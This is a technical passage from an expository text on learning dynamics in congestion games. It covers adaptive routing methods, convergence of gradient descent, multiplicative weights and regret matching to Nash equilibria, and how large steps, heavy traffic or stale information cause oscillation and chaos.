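The number of routes, P, can grow exponentially with the size of a network, but its logarithm grows at most about in proportion to that size. The bounds for UnixGrad, an earlier adaptive method, depend on T in the same way as AdaWeight's but grow in proportion to P instead of (ln P)^(3/2). Ignoring constants, in the network with a billion routes, UnixGrad's P/T² falls below 1 after about 33,000 rounds and AdaWeight's (ln P)^(3/2)/T² after 10. With random conditions, UnixGrad's bound takes about 10¹⁸ rounds to fall below 1, and AdaWeight's takes about 9,000.

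UnixGrad cannot simply switch to the distance that multiplicative weights uses, because it needs a finite limit on the distance between any two flows. The multiplicative weights distance is infinite when one flow uses a route that the other leaves empty. AdaWeight avoids the problem by basing its updates on the routes' accumulated scores.

A service must also avoid doing a billion calculations per round. It can do so with ordinary multiplicative weights. A route's cost is the sum of its roads' costs, so its weight is a product of one factor per road. Working backwards from the destination, the service can compute the total weight of all onward routes from each junction, then split drivers there among the outgoing roads in proportion to the weight of the routes through each. In the example, it needs only 60 road factors.

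Accelerated methods can't use this shortcut directly because they average flows, and the average of two such flows generally doesn't split into road factors. *Routing in an Uncertain World* solves this with AdaLight, a variant of AdaWeight that averages the loads on the roads instead and then finds splits at each junction that reproduce those loads. The computation per round grows only in proportion to the number of roads and junctions.

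### When convergence is exponential

Convergence can be faster than 1/T² if the potential is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, as it does in the two-road game. Vu and colleagues credit Nakamura, Sakaue and Yasuda (2020) with an exponential rate for congestion games under this condition. The potentials of larger networks are often not strongly convex.

Random costs rule out the exponential rate even if the condition holds. In Krichene and Bayen's analysis, the effect of the starting point still disappears exponentially, but the noise leaves an error proportional to the current step size. The steps must shrink to remove this error. With step sizes proportional to t^(−α), for α below 1, the expected distance to equilibrium shrinks as t^(−α).

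### A navigation service and separate drivers

The service in Vu and colleagues' model aims for an equilibrium out of self-interest, because users would stop following its advice if they could do better on another route. At a mean equilibrium, nobody gains on average by ignoring the advice. But the service chooses the whole flow, so the model describes separate drivers only if their own choices would add up to the same flow.

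They do under multiplicative weights, provided that drivers making the same trip start with the same probabilities, see the same costs and use the same steps. Each driver also has a selfish reason to use the rule, because it guarantees low regret whatever other drivers do. AdaWeight has no such justification. It requires every driver to take part in the test flow and use a step computed from costs across the whole network. Vu and colleagues prove that traffic converges if the whole flow follows AdaWeight, but not that a single driver would do well by using it.

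Drivers who don't use the service are also a source of randomness in the model. Their load on each road varies from day to day, independently of what the service recommends. This assumption fits drivers who choose their routes by habit. Selfish drivers would try to avoid congestion, so their load would depend on the recommended flow and the theorem would no longer apply.

Monnot and Piliouras, in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*, extended the low-regret result from infinitely small drivers to finitely many drivers who each control at most a fraction ε of the traffic. They assume that the slopes of all cost functions lie between two positive limits. In the long run, in all but a fraction of about ε^(1/4) of rounds, at most a fraction of about ε^(1/8) of the drivers can save more than about ε^(1/8) by switching routes. With a million equal drivers, ε^(1/8) is about 0.18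 before counting the constants, so the guarantee is loose even for a large city. With only a few drivers, low regret alone does not lead to a Nash equilibrium.

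## Finitely many players who randomise between routes

When a few players all switch to their best route at once, they can cycle forever. They can avoid this if each player picks routes at random and, in every round, shifts a little probability towards the routes with shorter expected travel times. We assume that every player learns the expected travel time of each of their routes, given the other players' current probabilities. This is a stronger form of full feedback than seeing one day's travel times.

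### The expected potential

For players who randomise independently of one another, Φ stands for the expected value of Rosenthal's potential. Its slope has the same meaning as in the game with a continuous flow. Suppose a player becomes slightly more likely, by an amount ε, to use road *e*. With that extra probability the player joins the others on the road, and Rosenthal's sum for the road gains one term, its cost at a load one higher than the others' load. So the expected potential rises by ε times the expected cost of the road to a player who uses it. Adding this up over the roads of a route *r* gives

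∂Φ/∂xᵢᵣ = cᵢᵣ,

where xᵢᵣ is the probability that player *i* takes route *r* and cᵢᵣ is the expected cost of that route to the player. Players who each do gradient descent on their own expected costs therefore do gradient descent on Φ together.

Unlike Beckmann's potential, the expected potential is not convex. Beckmann's potential curves upward because a large group of drivers raises the cost of a route by sending more of its own traffic along it. A single player who takes a route adds exactly one to its load, however rarely they take it. The route's expected cost to that player therefore does not depend on the player's own probabilities, so Φ is linear in them.

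Because Φ is linear in each player's probabilities, the players in any mixed state can switch, one at a time, to one of the routes they already use without raising Φ. So some pure state attains the lowest expected potential.

### Two players and two links

In the game of two balls and two bins, each link costs as much as its load. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities with which the two players use link A. The potential is 3 if they share a link and 2 if they split, so

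Φ = 2 + pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The potential Φ is lowest at the two splits, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The mixed equilibrium, where each player uses A with probability one half, is a saddle point with Φ = 2.5. The slope of Φ is zero there, but Φ rises if both players become more likely to use A and falls if one becomes more likely and the other equally less likely.

Link A costs the first player 1 + q on average and link B costs 2 − q, a difference of 2q − 1. Gradient descent moves probability in proportion to this difference:

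p′ = p − η(2q − 1)  and  q′ = q − η(2p − 1),

with any value below 0 or above 1 reset to that limit. (In the earlier convention this is a step size of 2η, because a shift between two routes is half the step times the cost difference.) Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the disagreement, p − q, grows by a factor of 1 + 2η per round. Adding them shows that the common bias, p + q − 1, shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η. With η = 0.1, these factors are 1.2 and 0.8.

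| Round | p | q | Largest deviation gain | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.610 | 0.590 | 0.130 | 2.520 |
| 5 | 0.558 | 0.508 | 0.059 | 2.501 |
| 10 | 0.573 | 0.449 | 0.065 | 2.493 |
| 15 | 0.658 | 0.349 | 0.110 | 2.453 |
| 20 | 0.885 | 0.118 | 0.091 | 2.206 |
| 22 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.000 |

The players first lose their shared preference for A and drift towards the mixed equilibrium. Meanwhile the small difference between their probabilities grows until they split between the routes. This happens for any initial difference as long as η is below one half. If the players start with exactly the same probability, the difference stays at zero and both settle at one half. These starts form a line in the square of all possible starts, so a start chosen at random has probability zero of lying on it.

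### Which equilibria attract play

Most mixed equilibria are saddles for the same reason. Φ is linear in each player's own probabilities, so it has no curvature when only one player moves. The curvatures in any full set of perpendicular directions add up to the same total, which is zero here, so if Φ curves upwards in one direction, it must curve downwards in another. Piliouras and colleagues call this the universal zero-trace law. It applies to every mixed equilibrium of a potential game, provided Φ has some curvature among the routes the players use there.

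They also note that a mixed equilibrium reveals little about what players want. When each player chooses each link with probability one half, both links have the same expected cost, so the state would still be an equilibrium if both players were trying to raise their costs.

The exceptions to the law are equilibria that Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009), in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, called weakly stable. An equilibrium is weakly stable if, when any player who randomises is fixed on any one of the routes they use, every other player who randomises is still indifferent between their own routes. The mixed equilibrium of the two-link game is not weakly stable, because if one player settles on A, the other strictly prefers B. Pure equilibria are always weakly stable, since nobody randomises.

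Some mixed equilibria are weakly stable too. If the two players have three identical links, one can stay on A while the other randomises between B and C in any proportion. But this depends on an exact tie between B and C. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the cost of each resource is drawn at random, every weakly stable equilibrium is pure with probability 1. They also proved that under multiplicative weights with small enough steps, which may differ between players, play converges to the set of weakly stable equilibria in every congestion game, so in almost all such games it converges to pure equilibria.

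Play that converges to a set can still keep moving within it. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, ruled this out for the replicator equation in games with linear costs. The replicator equation is the limit of multiplicative weights as the step size shrinks to zero. They first used the potential to show that play approaches a set of resting points. They then took the entropy distance to one of those points, added a term based on the probabilities of routes that cost more there than the ones in use, and showed that this sum falls once play comes near the point. Play therefore always converges to a single point, and from all starting points except a set of zero volume, that point is a weakly stable Nash equilibrium.

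Whether players randomise affects how well they do. If *n* players each choose among *n* identical links with equal probability, they are at an equilibrium, but when *n* is 1,000 the busiest link usually has 5 or 6 players. Panageas and Piliouras showed that from a random start the replicator equation almost surely leads to one player per link.

A pure equilibrium can attract very few starts as well. In the detour game, let *u* and *v* be the probabilities with which the players take their short routes. Then

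Φ = 3.2 + 0.2u + 0.2v − 1.6uv.

The saddle is at u = v = 1/8. Under gradient descent with small steps, players end at the inefficient equilibrium, where both take their detours, only if u + v starts below 1/4. This region contains 1/32 of all starting points.

If the cost of the shared road *y* were 0.5 times its load instead of 0.4, a player on the detour would be indifferent to switching alone. The detour state would still be a pure equilibrium and would pass the test for weak stability, but Φ would be 3.5 − 1.5uv, which is highest at that state. Play would move away from it after any nearby start in which both short routes have some probability. Piliouras and colleagues found the same pattern in textbook games built to have the worst possible equilibria. These games need exact ties of this kind, and in one with three players the bad equilibrium maximises the potential.

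At saddles where all players use the same strategy, Φ curves downwards in the directions in which their strategies start to differ. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026) adds a penalty for differences between their strategies, which turns such a saddle into a minimum.

### How many rounds it takes

The potential need not be convex for gradient descent to lower it. In the continuous flow, the proof of convergence used the fact that each population's new flow is its best choice given the posted costs. The same fact holds for a single player. Let *M*² be the sum of the squared changes in all players' probabilities in one round. If Φ kept its current slope, the move would lower it by at least *M*²/η, where η is the step size. Curvature can undo some of this. If the resulting error is at most L*M*² and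 η is no more than 1/(2L), at least half of the reduction remains:

Φ(x′) ≤ Φ(x) − *M*²/(2η).

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022), in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*, proved this for mirror descent, even if players use different rules from the family. Their general value for L is half the highest potential times the total number of strategies of all players. For two players and two links this value is 6, although ½ is enough.

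The next step is to show that a player with much to gain must move. The new strategy is the player's best choice given the current costs, so it can cost more than any single route only if the player has moved some distance. For gradient descent, the player's deviation gain is at most *K* times the distance moved, with

K = √2/η + C,

where C is the square root of the sum of the player's squared route costs.

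In any round in which some player could save more than ε, the players therefore move by more than ε/K in total, and Φ falls by more than ε²/(2ηK²). Since Φ can fall only from its highest value to its lowest, the number of such rounds is at most

2ηK² · (highest Φ − lowest Φ) / ε².

So within a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², the players reach an ε-equilibrium at least once, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. In the two-link example with ε = 0.1, the bound is about 3,500 rounds, but the players reach an ε-equilibrium in round 2.

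The players do not stay near the mixed equilibrium. The largest deviation gain is above 0.1 again from round 15 to round 19, as they leave the saddle, so the result covers only the best iterate. If the players' initial probabilities differ by a billionth instead of 0.02, they spend about a hundred rounds close to the mixed equilibrium before the bad rounds begin, and each further tenfold cut in the difference adds about 13 rounds. The number of bad rounds is finite, so the deviation gain tends to zero, but there is no fixed round by which the last bad one must have occurred.

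A computer searching for an equilibrium can avoid the problem by stopping at the first good round. Players could do the same if each ignored gains below ε, since play would stop changing once nobody could gain ε or more. In the example, play would stop near the saddle and never reach a split.

The bound is consistent with the hardness results for congestion games. Finding a pure equilibrium, even an approximate one, is hard in general, but the state reached here may be mixed. Finding a mixed equilibrium is hard when ε is exponentially small, and 1/ε² is then exponentially large.

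The bound also does not apply to multiplicative weights, although that rule lowers Φ as well. Suppose both players in the two-link game use A with probability 0.999999. Each could save almost 1 by switching to B, but multiplicative weights changes a probability in proportion to its current size, so the probability of B rises by only about a millionth in one round. Players can therefore move very little even when they could save a lot.

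Anagnostides and colleagues extended the argument to games that only nearly have a potential, such as those where players' costs on the same road differ slightly. If each player's saving from a switch matches the drop in Φ to within about δ, Φ keeps falling until play reaches an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance proportional to √δ. For larger δ, the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful.

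### A rule that needs no small steps

The limit of 1/(2L) can be very strict in a game with many players. A version of multiplicative weights that Palaiopanos and colleagues call the linear variant allows much larger steps. A player multiplies the probability of each route by one minus the step size times its expected cost, then rescales:

x′ᵢᵣ = xᵢᵣ · (1 − ηᵢcᵢᵣ) / (1 − ηᵢc̄ᵢ),

where c̄ᵢ is the player's average expected cost. The only condition is that ηᵢ times the highest cost the player could ever face is below 1, so that no factor reaches zero. Each player may use a different constant step. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that Φ then falls in every round unless play is at a resting point, in any congestion game, and with everyone moving at once.

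Their proof uses an inequality that Baum and Eagon published in the 1960s, which also underlies the Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard method for fitting hidden Markov models. The inequality applies to any polynomial P in the players' probabilities that has no negative coefficients. Suppose each probability is multiplied by the partial derivative of P with respect to it, and each player's probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. Baum and Eagon proved that this increases P unless it leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

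The reason is that P is a sum of positive terms, each a product of probabilities. When the probabilities change from x to x′, P is multiplied by the average of its terms' growth factors, weighted by each term's current share of P. Logarithms are concave, so the logarithm of this average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms. The average of the logarithms is a sum over players of positive multiples of Σ x′ ln(x′/x). This is the distance that multiplicative weights uses, and it is never negative.

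To apply the inequality, Palaiopanos and colleagues subtract Φ from a constant. With two players, two links and a step of 1/3, the polynomial is 4 − Φ, which is

P = 1 · (probability of sharing) + 2 · (probability of splitting).

Its derivative with respect to the first player's probability of A is q + 2(1 − q), which is 3 minus the expected cost of A. Multiplying each route's probability by 3 − c, where c is the route's expected cost, and then rescaling gives the same result as multiplying by 1 − c/3 and rescaling, which is the linear rule. From p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the players move to about 0.632 and 0.368, and Φ falls from 2.48 to 2.465. In general, the condition on the step makes the constant large enough that no coefficient of P is negative.

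Even the largest allowed steps do not overshoot in this game. The highest cost is 2, so the step must be below ½. If both players use A with probability 0.9, a step of 0.49 lowers that probability to 0.574 in one round, and steps closer to ½ bring it closer to 0.5 but never below. The more familiar exponential form of multiplicative weights can overshoot and cycle when its steps are this large.

If every route starts with positive probability and the resting points are isolated, play converges to a Nash equilibrium. If it converged to any other resting point, some unused route there would be faster than the routes in use. Near that point, the faster route's probability would grow every round, so it could not shrink to zero. The equilibrium may be mixed, as it is when the two players start with identical probabilities. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and a player who starts with almost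 no probability on the best route can take a long time to find it.

### Regret matching

Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, needs no step size, unlike gradient descent and multiplicative weights. The player keeps a running total for each route of how much they would have saved by always taking it, and picks each route with a probability proportional to its total, treating negative totals as zero. A variant called regret matching⁺, which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, resets negative totals to zero in every round. Programs that play poker at a superhuman level have used this variant. Whether either rule reaches Nash equilibria in potential games remained open for two decades, until Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) showed in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* that regret matching⁺ does so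 at a polynomial rate and that the original rule can be exponentially slow.

The proof for regret matching⁺ is short if players take turns. When a player updates, their expected cost falls by at least the square of their deviation gain, divided by the sum of their running totals. With *m* routes and costs that vary by at most 1, this sum is at most *m*√t after *t* rounds. Suppose that in every round somebody could save more than ε. Then Φ falls by at least ε²/(*m*√t) in round *t*, and over T rounds these reductions add up to at least ε²√T/*m*. Since this cannot exceed the range of Φ, T is at most

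(*m* · range of Φ)² / ε⁴.

In the two-link game with ε = 0.1, the bound is 40,000 rounds. If the totals never exceed a fixed limit, the bound grows only as 1/ε². Players can keep the totals within a limit by giving less weight to older rounds. For example, shrinking all totals by 1 per cent in every round lowers the bound in the two-link game to about 2,000 rounds. It is still unknown whether the totals can grow as fast as √t in a potential game.

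Simultaneous updates are harder to analyse because players can overshoot. If both players start on A, each sees that B would have saved them 1, so both move to B with certainty. In the next round A would have saved them 1, which makes the totals for the two links equal, and both players choose each link with probability one half from then on. The first move was far too large because the players had no earlier totals to limit its effect. As the totals grow, each new round changes the probabilities less. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that large deviation gains make the totals grow, so overshooting cannot go on forever.

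| Rule | Conditions | Rounds to an ε-equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Regret matching⁺ | Players take turns | 1/ε⁴ |
| Regret matching⁺ | Players take turns and totals stay bounded | 1/ε² |
| Regret matching⁺ with forgetting | Players take turns | 1/ε² |
| Regret matching⁺ | Simultaneous, symmetric game, identical starts | 1/ε⁴ |
| Regret matching⁺ | Simultaneous, any potential game, totals start high enough | 1/ε⁴ |
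| Regret matching⁺ | Simultaneous, any potential game, totals start at zero | 1/ε⁸ |
| Regret matching | Either order | Can be exponential in the number of strategies |

Most of these bounds assume that players skip an update if they could save at most ε, so play stops changing once it reaches an ε-equilibrium.

The original rule is slow because negative totals can build up. In the game that Anagnostides and colleagues constructed, both players receive the same payoff, and a chain of small improvements leads to the best outcome. While the players are at one link of the chain, the strategy needed for a later link does badly, and its total falls far below zero. When that strategy becomes the best one, the player does not try it until its total has climbed back to zero. Each wait is longer than the last by a growing factor, and with eleven strategies per player, one wait lasts more than 600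 million rounds. Resetting negative totals to zero removes the wait.

### Why low regret is not enough

The original regret matching rule has low regret throughout those 600 million rounds. When traffic is a continuous flow, low regret keeps it near equilibrium on most days because Beckmann's potential is convex. With a few players who randomise, this argument fails because the expected potential isn't convex.

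Regret compares a player's total cost only with the cost of one fixed route, so players can coordinate on a pattern that beats every fixed route and is still not an equilibrium. Suppose that each link in the two-link game also has a slow lane, which adds 0.4 to the cost of using the link. The first player takes the slow lane of A on odd days and of B on even days, and the second player does the reverse. They never share a link, so each has a cost of 1.4 a day. A player who always took the fast lane of A would share the link every other day and have an average cost of 1.5. Neither player has any regret in the long run, yet each could reduce their cost by 0.4 every day by moving to the fast lane of the link they are already using.

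The players' joint choices over time form a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because their choices are correlated through the day. A rule that follows this pattern, but switches to multiplicative weights if the other player ever breaks it, is still a no-regret rule.

The slow lane is a strictly dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy has a lower cost whatever the other players do. Piliouras and colleagues proved that in some games with linear costs, players with no-regret rules can play only strictly dominated strategies in every round, while their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium at the fast rate of 1/T. These rules, like the one in the example, are chosen to produce this behaviour. Under ordinary multiplicative weights, players would abandon the slow lane, because its probability shrinks relative to the fast lane's in every round.

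Kleinberg and colleagues also point to a load-balancing game in which some correlated equilibria are exponentially worse than any mixed Nash equilibrium. Players can sometimes reach a coarse correlated equilibrium far sooner than a Nash equilibrium. In the slow game for regret matching, the players' average play comes within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium after about 1/ε² rounds, but play itself takes time exponential in 1/ε to come within ε of a Nash equilibrium.

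Low regret does guarantee a Nash equilibrium if every player's probabilities settle down, as Anagnostides and colleagues explain in their 2022 paper. Once the probabilities stop changing, the players choose independently, so their average play becomes a coarse correlated equilibrium without any correlation. Each player's best fixed route is then a best response to the others' fixed probabilities, so a player with no regret cannot gain by changing alone. In the slow-lane example, the probabilities never settle because both players switch links every day.

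## Steps that are too large

Mirror descent lowers the potential Φ in every round as long as the step size stays below a limit that depends on how steeply costs rise. With larger steps, the players' moves can raise Φ together even though each move would lower it if everyone else stayed put.

In the two-road game, where the delay on road one equals its load and the delay on road two is half its load, a third of the traffic takes road one at equilibrium. With step size η, each round of gradient descent multiplies the distance from this split by 1 − 0.75η, which is 0.625 for the earlier step of 0.5. A step of 4 gives a factor of −2, so the traffic lands on the other side of the equilibrium, twice as far away. If road one starts with 0.34 of the traffic, its share goes to 0.32, 0.36, 0.28, 0.44, 0.12, 0.76 and then 0. After that, all the traffic switches roads every round.

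When all the traffic is on road two, the cost is 0.5 on that road and 0 on road one. Moving any amount less than two thirds of the traffic to road one would lower Φ from 0.25, but all of it moves, and Φ rises to 0.5. Drivers' average cost over the cycle is 0.75, compared with 1/3 at equilibrium, while a driver who always took road two would have an average cost of only 0.25.

The convergence theorem covers steps up to 1 in this game, but larger steps can also converge. A step of 4/3 reaches the equilibrium in one round. With steps between 4/3 and 8/3, the traffic overshoots the equilibrium in each round but still gets closer to it. With steps above 8/3, the traffic moves away from the equilibrium.

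### Two players who swing together

Multiplicative weights can also overshoot. Suppose two players choose between links A and B, each of which costs half its load, and both start with the same probability *x* of choosing A. Each player's expected cost is then (1 + *x*)/2 on A and (2 − *x*)/2 on B, a difference of *x* − ½.

The rule is easiest to follow in terms of the log-odds of link A, z = ln(x/(1 − x)), because multiplying a probability by e^(−η·cost) subtracts η times the cost from its logarithm. Each round therefore gives

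z′ = z − η(x − ½) = z − (η/2) · tanh(z/2).

Close to zero, tanh(z/2) is about z/2, so near the equilibrium at z = 0 each round multiplies *z* by about 1 − η/4. The equilibrium is stable for these players only if η is below 8. Above 8, small deviations grow until tanh starts to level off toward −1 or 1, and the players end up in a cycle in which *z* changes sign every round.

Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that, for η = 10, almost all identical starts lead to this cycle. Players who both start at 0.6 go to 0.36, 0.70, 0.24 and 0.81, and soon alternate between about 0.855 and 0.145 forever. In the first round, the expected potential would fall from 1.260 to 1.236 if only one player moved, but it rises to 1.271 because both move.

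The cycle lasts only if the players start with identical log-odds. Any difference between them grows in every round, and near the cycle it more than doubles each round. A difference of a billionth therefore breaks the cycle within about 30 rounds, after which the players settle on separate links.

### Unequal links and chaos

Palaiopanos and colleagues also studied links that cost 0.25 and 0.35 times their load, with η = 40. At the mixed equilibrium, both players choose the lower-cost link with probability ¾. When the players start with the same probabilities, the update is z′ = z − 24(x − ¾), and its steps are again too large for play to settle. They proved that this rule has a cycle of length three, in which the probability goes from about 0.42 to 0.9995, then to 0.83 and back to 0.42.

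Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous rule on an interval is chaotic if it has a cycle of length three. We can see why by dividing the range of the cycle into a lower interval, from 0.42 to 0.83, and an upper interval, from 0.83 to 0.9995. In one round, 0.42 goes to 0.9995 and 0.83 goes to 0.42. Because the rule is continuous, the points between them must cover every value from 0.42 to 0.9995, which includes both intervals. In the upper interval, 0.83 goes to 0.42 and 0.9995 goes to 0.83, so its points cover the lower interval.

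Players in the lower interval can therefore go to either interval, and some players in the upper interval go to the lower one. For any sequence of intervals that never has the upper one twice in a row, some starting probability follows that sequence. There are more than two million such sequences of 30 rounds. A sequence that repeats every *k* rounds gives a cycle of length *k*, so the rule has cycles of every length. Uncountably many other sequences never repeat, and players who follow them never settle into a cycle. Li and Yorke also found an uncountable set of starting probabilities from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate.

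The theorem does not show that play from a typical starting point behaves this way. Nearby play moves away from the three-round cycle, because a small deviation from it grows more than tenfold every three rounds. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) gives conditions under which a rule in this family has a cycle that attracts nearby play, so regular play and chaotic paths can exist in the same game.

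### The linear rule

Palaiopanos and colleagues compared the exponential and linear forms of multiplicative weights with the same parameter, ε = 1 − e^(−10), or η = 10 in the exponential form. With the linear form, two players who start at 0.6 on the equal links reach 0.50002 after one round and stay near one half. The linear form also converges on the unequal links.

Part of this contrast comes from how the two forms use ε. For small costs, the exponential form with η = 10 reacts about ten times as strongly as the linear form with a step just below 1. With η = 1, the exponential form would also settle on the equal links. The linear form is stable there because its step times the highest possible cost must be below 1, which rules out very strong reactions.

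That condition is not always enough, even though Palaiopanos and colleagues state their theorem for every congestion game. Suppose four players choose between two links, and each link costs almost nothing for a lone player but 1 for every player once two or more share it. All four start by choosing link A with probability 0.6 and use a step of 0.99, which the condition allows. Link A costs 0.936 on average and link B 0.784, so the probability of choosing A falls to 0.33, and the expected potential rises from 2.16 to 2.21. The probability ends up swinging between about 0.89 and 0.11. Choosing each link with probability 0.5 is stable for these players only if the step is below about 0.94.

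The kind of polynomial their proof relies on cannot exist in this example. If it did, Baum and Eagon's inequality would force the potential to fall.

### More traffic acts like a larger step

Overshooting does not require players who react strongly to each minute of delay. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, showed that enough traffic has the same effect. They studied a continuous flow of N units of traffic on two roads whose costs are α and β times their loads. If a share *x* takes road one, multiplicative weights changes the log-odds of road one by

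z′ = z − a(x − b), with a = η(α + β)N and b = β/(α + β).

Here *b* is road one's share at equilibrium, which does not depend on N. The step size and the amount of traffic appear only as the product ηN, so doubling the traffic has the same effect as doubling the step. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) notes that multiplying all costs by a constant and dividing the step by the same constant leaves play unchanged. It also proves that chaos can occur even when one of the two routes has a fixed cost.

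Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance from it by 1 − ab(1 − b), so the equilibrium becomes unstable when *a* exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)). In the two-road game, this happens when ηN exceeds 6. Drivers with η = 0.5 can settle with fewer than 12 units of traffic but not with more. Chotibut and colleagues call this limit on traffic the system's carrying capacity.

If the two roads are identical, traffic above the limit ends up in a two-round cycle from almost every start. Small increases in traffic have large effects at first:

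| Traffic relative to capacity | Share on the busier road | Total cost relative to equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 105% | 69% | 1.14 |
| 125% | 86% | 1.50 |
| 150% | 93% | 1.74 |
| 250% | 99% | 1.97 |

The worst possible ratio is 2, when everyone takes the same road. If the roads differ, enough traffic always leads to Li–Yorke chaos. The two-player version of this result, described in *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (2018), requires both players to start identically. But a continuous flow that follows one common rule has only one split between the roads, so the result holds for any starting split. Chotibut and colleagues extended their results to more than two routes, polynomial costs and drivers who react with different strengths.

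Yet the average share on each road converges to the equilibrium share, even when play is chaotic. The total change in *z* over T rounds is −a times the sum of the deviations x − b. Since *z* stays within fixed limits, the average deviation must shrink to zero as T grows. Gradient descent lacks this property because it resets negative flows to zero. In the two-road game with a step of 4, it puts half the traffic on road one on average, instead of the equilibrium share of a third.

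The correct average split does not help drivers much, because total cost still exceeds its equilibrium value by an amount proportional to the variance of the split. With 25 per cent too much traffic on identical roads, a driver who stayed on one road would have a cost a third lower than the average driver's. The drivers' average regret therefore stays positive, and the results for drivers with low regret do not apply to them.

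Steeper costs make the problem worse. Piliouras and colleagues considered two identical roads whose cost is the *p*-th power of the load. Above the stability limit, traffic again ends up in a two-round cycle, and as traffic grows, the cycle's cost approaches 2 to the power *p* times the equilibrium cost. If *p* is 4, it approaches 16 times the equilibrium cost, and doubling the traffic requires a step 16 times smaller for stability.

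### Acting on old information

Drivers who adjust continuously can also overshoot if their information is out of date. Fischer and Vöcking (2005), in *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information*, modelled drivers who reconsider their route at random times and consult a bulletin board that updates only at intervals. They showed that drivers who always switch to the better route make traffic oscillate, no matter how often the board updates.

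Suppose there are two identical roads whose costs equal their loads, a board lists each road's cost, and drivers reconsider about once per unit of time. Until the board updates, everyone who reconsiders chooses the road with the lower listed cost, even after it has become the busier one. If the board updates once per unit of time, each road's share of the drivers eventually swings between 73 and 27 per cent. If it updates ten times as often, the swings shrink to between 52.5 and 47.5 per cent but never stop.

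A smoother rule prevents this. Suppose drivers who reconsider switch with a probability of μ times the saving shown on the board. If the cost of each road rises by *s* per unit of load and the board updates every T units of time, each update period multiplies a small distance from the even split by about 1 − μsT, so the traffic settles if μsT is below 2. The age of the information acts like a step size. Fischer proved for general networks that traffic converges if drivers reduce their switching rate in inverse proportion to the product of the steepest cost slope and the length of the update period.

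Information may also arrive continuously but late. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (Scherrer and Perrig, 2020) analyses computers that choose between two equal paths through a network and see each path's cost after a fixed delay. If the computers always switch to the path that seems to have the lower cost, any delay makes the paths' shares of traffic oscillate endlessly. When each computer reviews its choice 0.3 times per unit of time on average and the delay is 2, each path's share swings between about 73 and 27 per cent.

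They also simulated Fischer and Vöcking's rule with one review per unit of time and the same delay of 2 units. With μ = 1 the swings never died out, with μ = 0.5 the traffic overshot but settled, and with μ = 0.1 it approached the even split without overshooting. These results match the theory of delay equations. Near the even split, swings die out if μ times the delay is below π/2 (about 1.57), and the traffic never overshoots if that product is below 1/e (about 0.37). In the three simulations, the product was 2, 1 and 0.2.

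### What the remedies require players to know

The most direct remedy is a step below the smoothness limit. To choose one, players must know how steep the roads are and how much traffic adjusts at the same time, and they must revise the step if traffic grows. Drivers who imitate others need less information if they use the elasticity correction of Ackermann and colleagues. In their example, a few drivers use a link whose travel time is the *d*-th power of its load, and most use a link with a fixed travel time. Without the correction, the first link's travel time would rise by about *d* times the gap between the two travel times. Drivers can avoid this by dividing their switching probability by *d*. They must know *d*, but not the steepest slope.

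Steps that shrink over time require no knowledge of the network, because they eventually fall below any limit. But that can take a long time. If 1,000 units of traffic use the two-road game and the step in round *t* is 1/√t, the equilibrium remains unstable for about 27,800 rounds, or 76 years of daily commuting. If traffic grows in proportion to √t, ηN never falls, and Chotibut and colleagues show that play on unequal roads can then stay chaotic forever. They also doubt that shrinking steps describe people, because someone with a tiny step hardly learns.

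Players can also change the rule. The linear form requires them to know the highest cost they could face and, as the four-player example shows, sometimes to leave a margin. Giving less weight to old costs avoids chaos under some conditions, according to *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026). The same paper reports that earlier studies still found chaos when learning rates differed between players or adapted over time. The adaptive method in *Routing in an Uncertain World* does converge without knowledge of the cost functions, but only if a single service routes all the traffic.

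A central planner can also find a workable step size by trial and error. In *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas*, simulated traffic swung between routes because the program moved every trip it rerouted to the faster route. When the swings became obvious, the researchers discarded the latest round and reran it with a smaller share of trips rerouted. Real commuters can't do this because they can't undo a drive they have already made.

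Even players who know the right step may not want to use it. If everyone else switches cautiously, the better path stays better for a while, so a selfish user gains by switching to it at once. If enough users do this, the oscillation returns. Scherrer and Perrig, who point out this problem, propose two schemes for network operators to enforce caution. In one, users must register for a path for a fixed interval, and only a limited share of those on the worse path may switch for the next interval. The limit is low enough that the better path remains better after the move, so users already on it have no reason to leave. The other scheme penalizes switching. Scherrer and Perrig proved that under either scheme, following the stable strategy is in each user's own interest if everyone else does so.

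## Players who see only the route they took

The players who randomised between routes in the earlier sections knew the expected travel time of every route, but a driver who learns only from their own trips does not. With semi-bandit feedback, the driver sees the time on each road they used, and with bandit feedback, only the total. To learn about other roads, the driver must sometimes take ones that look bad. There can also be far too many routes to try one by one. A chain of 19 links with two parallel roads on each link has 38 roads but 524,288 routes.

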